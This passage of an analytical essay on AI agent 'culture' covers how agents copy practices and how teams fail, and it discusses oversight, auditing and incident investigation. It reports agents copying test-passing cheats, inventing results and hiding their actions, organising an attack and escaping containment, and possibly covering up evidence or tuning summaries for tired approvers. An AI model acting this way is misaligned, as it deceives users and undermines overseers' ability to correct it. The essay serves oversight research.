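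Other researchers treat machines as participants. In a blog post quoted in Strategic Finance's *Understanding Machine Behavior*, Rahwan's group called machines "a new class of actors". Jones and Hauert use the word "culture" for what their agents produced, as does *TerraLingua*. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, warning that AI could replace people entirely in producing, selecting and passing on culture.

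Research on animals provides the best case for calling a machine's practice cultural even if the machine doesn't understand it. Biologists look for copying, persistence and differences between communities. They accept that bumblebees can transmit a foraging technique culturally, though nobody has shown that bees invent values or understand why the technique works. It would be inconsistent to demand more of machines.

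The technology account fits much of Moltbook. Many agents carry their owners' interests and style, and the viral posts don't trace back to clearly autonomous agents, so calling all this the agents' culture would hide the role people play in it. The conversations also show little sign of persistence. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that in longer exchanges the features of the opening post lost half their strength in less than one step.

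The German wikis fit the participant account better. Agents copied the labels "R4" and "#4", which no person had chosen. The labels outlasted the agents that wrote them, and different pages kept different ones. One can still call the models a technology, but that does not explain why a page has one label rather than the other, which depends on what earlier agents wrote there. In the Village, the Heifer claim also spread by copying and persisted, but there is only one Village, so there is no second group to compare it with.

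The argument about innovation has also weakened since early 2025. Peng and colleagues' agents, for example, improved their packing programs by running experiments. The agents did not choose their own goal, so they met only part of Farrell and colleagues' standard. But a population can have traditions without meeting any of it, as bees do. "Culture" is therefore a reasonable word for the wiki labels but premature for most of Moltbook.

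### Measuring instruments that change culture

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, takes a position between the two accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (October 2026), written with Douglas Guilbeault and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan. They still call AI a cultural and social technology, but also describe a model as "a new actor" that changes the culture it helps researchers study.

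They draw from this what they playfully call an uncertainty principle. In physics, the more precisely one knows a particle's position, the less precisely one can know its momentum. In their version, the more precisely AI models can describe a culture's present state, the less reliably researchers can predict its future, because people use the same technology to build agents that act within that culture. In one of their examples, a pollster discovers a new group of like-minded voters. Campaigns then write messages that change what the group's members think, so the pollster's description becomes a poor guide to the next election.

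There is good evidence that these tools alter culture, such as the spread of chatbot vocabulary in podcasts. The claim that greater precision makes prediction worse is more speculative. A description changes culture only if people act on it, so a crude one that many people use can have larger effects than a precise one that nobody uses. Greater precision therefore makes prediction worse only where it leads people to use the tools more.

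The effect can also make the designs described above less reliable. On the wikis, agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5 per cent of the time. The full record is now public, so developers may train later models on it, and those models might write "R4" more often without seeing it on a page. The same agreement among agents would then be weaker evidence of copying. Researchers can limit the problem by testing isolated agents again with each new model and by planting words that they have never published.

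## What machine culture requires of oversight

Developers usually decide whether a model is safe by testing that model. If agents copy one another and leave records for their successors, such tests may miss something important. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers mostly test models alone.
2. Groups of agents can do things that no member does alone.
3. Practices can outlast the agents that began them.
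4. Tests of single models therefore do not settle how a population of agents will behave.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stated that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. Researchers have since tested many groups of AI systems, but METR (June 2026) still described assessing a single model at its public release as the current standard. The evidence for the other two premises includes the large groups of Llama agents that reversed a single agent's preference, and the wiki labels that stayed in use after the agents that coined them had gone.

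Tests of single models can still be informative. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict what emerges when agents interact. This seems too strong, because Flint and colleagues simulated groups of thousands from the recorded responses of single agents, and a tester can show a single agent a made-up record of its teammates' work.

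But the tester has to guess what real records will contain. Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A tester who invents the examples may therefore underestimate how often agents copy cheats.

### Teams with one goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

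No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements, so the agents had to choose between them. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. The average cost was therefore at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a developer could not have predicted the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

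Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The ordinary teams did all three less often than single agents.

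The researchers also tried several remedies. In some teams, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In others, the manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows, in percentage points, how much these changes improved sepsis detection and how much of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

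| Set-up | Improvement over an ordinary team | Improvement that the three behaviours do not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting somebody to check the whole program. The document had little effect on checking, and probably made each programmer more cautious about its own part. Using both was the most reliable remedy. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

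This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, but the evidence is weaker for news recommendations, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. All five models were Claude models. The comparison also assumes that the single agent balanced safety and cost correctly.

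### Teams with different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. Their 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. In all four settings, a single agent serving everyone got better overall results than a team with one agent per user.

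The difference was largest for the computing budget, which was too small for all the users' jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent, and a team without messaging achieved 7 per cent.

The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action on the computing budget fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

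The group orders failed for a different reason. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its context window only 47 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This happened because agents could place an order before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns if checkout was blocked until it had read its messages, and in 46 per cent without the block.

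### Where these failures fit

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between competitors in a market.

The sepsis teams are a clear case of miscoordination. Paliskara and colleagues' teams fall under conflict because their users wanted different things. But the users' requests allowed for compromise, so the idle agents and unread messages look more like miscoordination. The attack on Hugging Face resembles collusion, although the agents were not competitors.

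Copying can contribute to all three. The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security. Copying fits best under network effects, which include errors that pass from agent to agent. None of the seven specifically covers practices that outlast the agents, so an assessor using the list as a checklist could overlook old files and pages.

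### Would training each model well be enough?

A developer could reply that well-trained agents have little bad behaviour to copy from one another. The best evidence is Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments.

Training would not have to work on every agent. In Hu and colleagues' formula, a cheat spreads when *R* is above 1. If a share *r* of agents never copies cheats but otherwise performs like the rest, *R* is multiplied by 1 − *r*. A cheat with an *R* of 2 would therefore fade once more than half of the agents resisted it. Partial success helps less when honest solutions almost never pass, as in Vaid's experiments, because *R* is then very large and nearly all the accepted examples are cheats.

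However, Vaid's experiments all involved the same kind of cheat, and resistance to one cheat does not reliably predict resistance to another. Opus 4.7, for example, copied one of Hu and colleagues' cheats far more often than the other. The team failures also did not begin with a bad example. The sepsis programmers mostly did their assigned jobs, and nobody checked the result. Neither team study included Opus 5.5, so neither shows whether a model that resists cheating also takes responsibility for a team's work.

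Most of the evidence for testing groups of AI systems comes from tasks that researchers made impossible or paired with a faulty test. It shows that groups can behave worse than their members, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Better training would probably make many of these failures rarer, but developers would still need to test groups to find out which remained.

Such tests take a lot of compute. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once, with teams of Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages, took about 3.4 billion tokens. Twenty repetitions, their usual number, would take about 68 billion. Testers also need to use realistic group sizes. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent sees a different piece of a flag. Accuracy rose with group size up to about 16 agents and then fell, so a test with 16 agents would have overestimated the accuracy of a group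 of 64.

### Where an overseer can act

An overseer can limit what agents see of one another's work. This prevents copying, but it also prevents agents from helping one another, which hurts performance much more in some settings than in others. Teams without messages did badly on the computing budget, but at the clinic they did as well as teams with messages, or better, for four of the five models. The clinic's agents could still read shared patient notes, which suggests that a good shared record can sometimes replace messages.

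The pattern of connections between agents may also matter. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34 per cent of agents when the links were random and 26 per cent when agents were in tight clusters, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

Overseers can also change what a shared record marks as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. Hidden tests take time to write and may contain mistakes. A disclaimer is easier to add but had little effect. When the record carried a note that it was for information only, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated fell from 86 to 80 per cent. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help more, since agents sometimes copied those too, but Vaid has not tested this.

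Early text strongly influences what later agents write, so an overseer can try to write first. The safety document is one example, and the code queue is another. In the code queue, ordinary teams achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value. Teams achieved 97 per cent when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead began by dropping the least important change. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, so the shared priorities seem to have mattered most for them. Writing first takes little effort, but a mistake in the first note can spread as easily as the rest of it.

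Overseers also choose how long to keep records. Deleting old notes can remove a bad practice, but it can also remove lessons that later agents then have to relearn. Deletion may not work if agents keep rewriting the content, as the agents in Jones and Hauert's study did with stories. An overseer can hide a record from agents and still keep a copy for investigators. This happened by accident with the German wikis, and De Marzo and colleagues know of no other case in the wild with a complete public record of what agents wrote to each other.

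Finally, developers decide which outputs enter training. This choice has the widest reach because those outputs shape every copy of the next model. Strict filtering discards useful material, and a filter that screens for visible signs of a trait can miss one passed on through apparently unrelated data. Vaid considers it an open problem whether accepted cheats in a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

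The evidence is strongest for changing what the record marks as accepted, because Vaid varied the label while keeping the cheat the same. Filtering training data has the least support, since nobody has yet traced a practice from a group of agents through training data to the next model.

### Complete logs that people can't understand

All these choices depend on people knowing what agents are doing, and a complete log may not be enough. The agents on the July 2026 message board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours.

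*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI work can overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

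Agents' language also makes oversight harder, for example when some groups develop compressed codes. An outsider may know every word in a message and still not know what the group means by it. Overseers can have another model translate or summarise the messages, but summaries lose details and can be biased, as METR's analysis agents showed. Requiring plain language would make agents easier to follow, but it would also make their messages longer and their work slower.

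Even when a log is unreadable, an investigator can use it to find out which agent first used an expression and which agents repeated it after seeing it. But somebody has to understand the practice to judge whether it is harmful.

This also requires an accurate log. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their tools for observing agents as carefully as other critical security systems.

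Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of AI research, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop developing it until they can. Auditors could also ask people to explain the terms and rules that their company's agents use. The obvious drawback is that work could advance only as fast as people can understand it. Audits would also only sample the work, so some contributions that nobody understands would get through.

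### What oversight does to the overseer

Even a readable log needs an alert and skilled reader. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. An agent's requests for permission are frequent and nearly always harmless, so the user begins to approve them without much thought. The user also gets worse at the underlying work by doing less of it. When something unusual goes wrong, the person who has to step in is out of practice and may not know what the agent has been doing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation.

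Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. This is the same problem as raters preferring particular words, except that the raters' judgement gets worse over time. The loop weakens the hope that good training will make oversight unnecessary, because that training partly depends on human judgement.

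Bodkin and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports. The best experiments it cites are by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without working significantly faster on average. This is good evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill. It seems plausible that experienced overseers also lose skills after months of supervising agents, but these experiments did not test that.

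People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions while its plan is under way. They recommend, among other things, that overseers regularly do the work without AI, take turns reviewing, and form their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. These measures take time, and users may dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully people review is also a form of workplace surveillance.

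### Incident records and independent investigation

Some failures will get past both tests and overseers, so learning from them afterwards matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

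In a proposal published on 28 July 2026, METR said a thorough investigation would ask what motivated the agents and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation of the message board had a narrow remit and no access to the main model, and fell well short of this proposal.

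Public records contain much less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting to existing databases is voluntary, so the databases usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's written reasoning. For instance, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in a short AI-generated summary, which is enough to count the incidents but not to work out what caused them.

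*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. It divides the causes of incidents into problems in the system, such as dangerous training data, problems in the context, such as malicious instructions on a web page, and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Investigators who want to find out whether one agent copied a practice from another also need to know what each agent could read before it acted. A report on a single agent would omit this unless it included other agents' messages and files.

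Investigators should not presume misalignment, either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action does not by itself prove misalignment, and that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The cause matters because an agent that copied a teammate's mistake needs a different remedy from one that set out to deceive.

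It is also unclear who should have the power to investigate. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes, but it could work only with the company's consent. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked OpenAI to list all such incidents and explain how it had missed nearly 20,000 messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The company could choose how fully to answer. Arnold and Llerena, in a commentary quoted by Common Dreams, call for a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

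Investigators can begin work before an incident occurs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* recommends regular outside assessments of how developers use AI internally. An assessment of a whole company can cover its agents' shared files and habits, which a test of one new model would miss.

### Keeping useful conventions

Banning every rule that agents make up for themselves would often be a mistake. Hammond and colleagues list norms and conventions among the promising ways to reduce miscoordination, and the failures in the code queue suggest why. Ordinary teams put only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs of changes in order of importance, while the single agent did so for at least 97 per cent. The teams did much better once they had a shared rule about what came first.

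Conventions that agents invent can be just as useful. The message board's rules about ownership and waiting helped agents share files and also organise an attack, so an overseer has to look at what a convention is used for as well as how it works. Banning "HOLD" would not have made the attack acceptable, and it would have deprived agents doing legitimate work of a simple way to ask others to wait.

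The best candidates to keep are conventions that people can understand and that make oversight easier. The message board's cryptographic signatures are a good example, because an investigator could use them to tell which messages came from the same agent.
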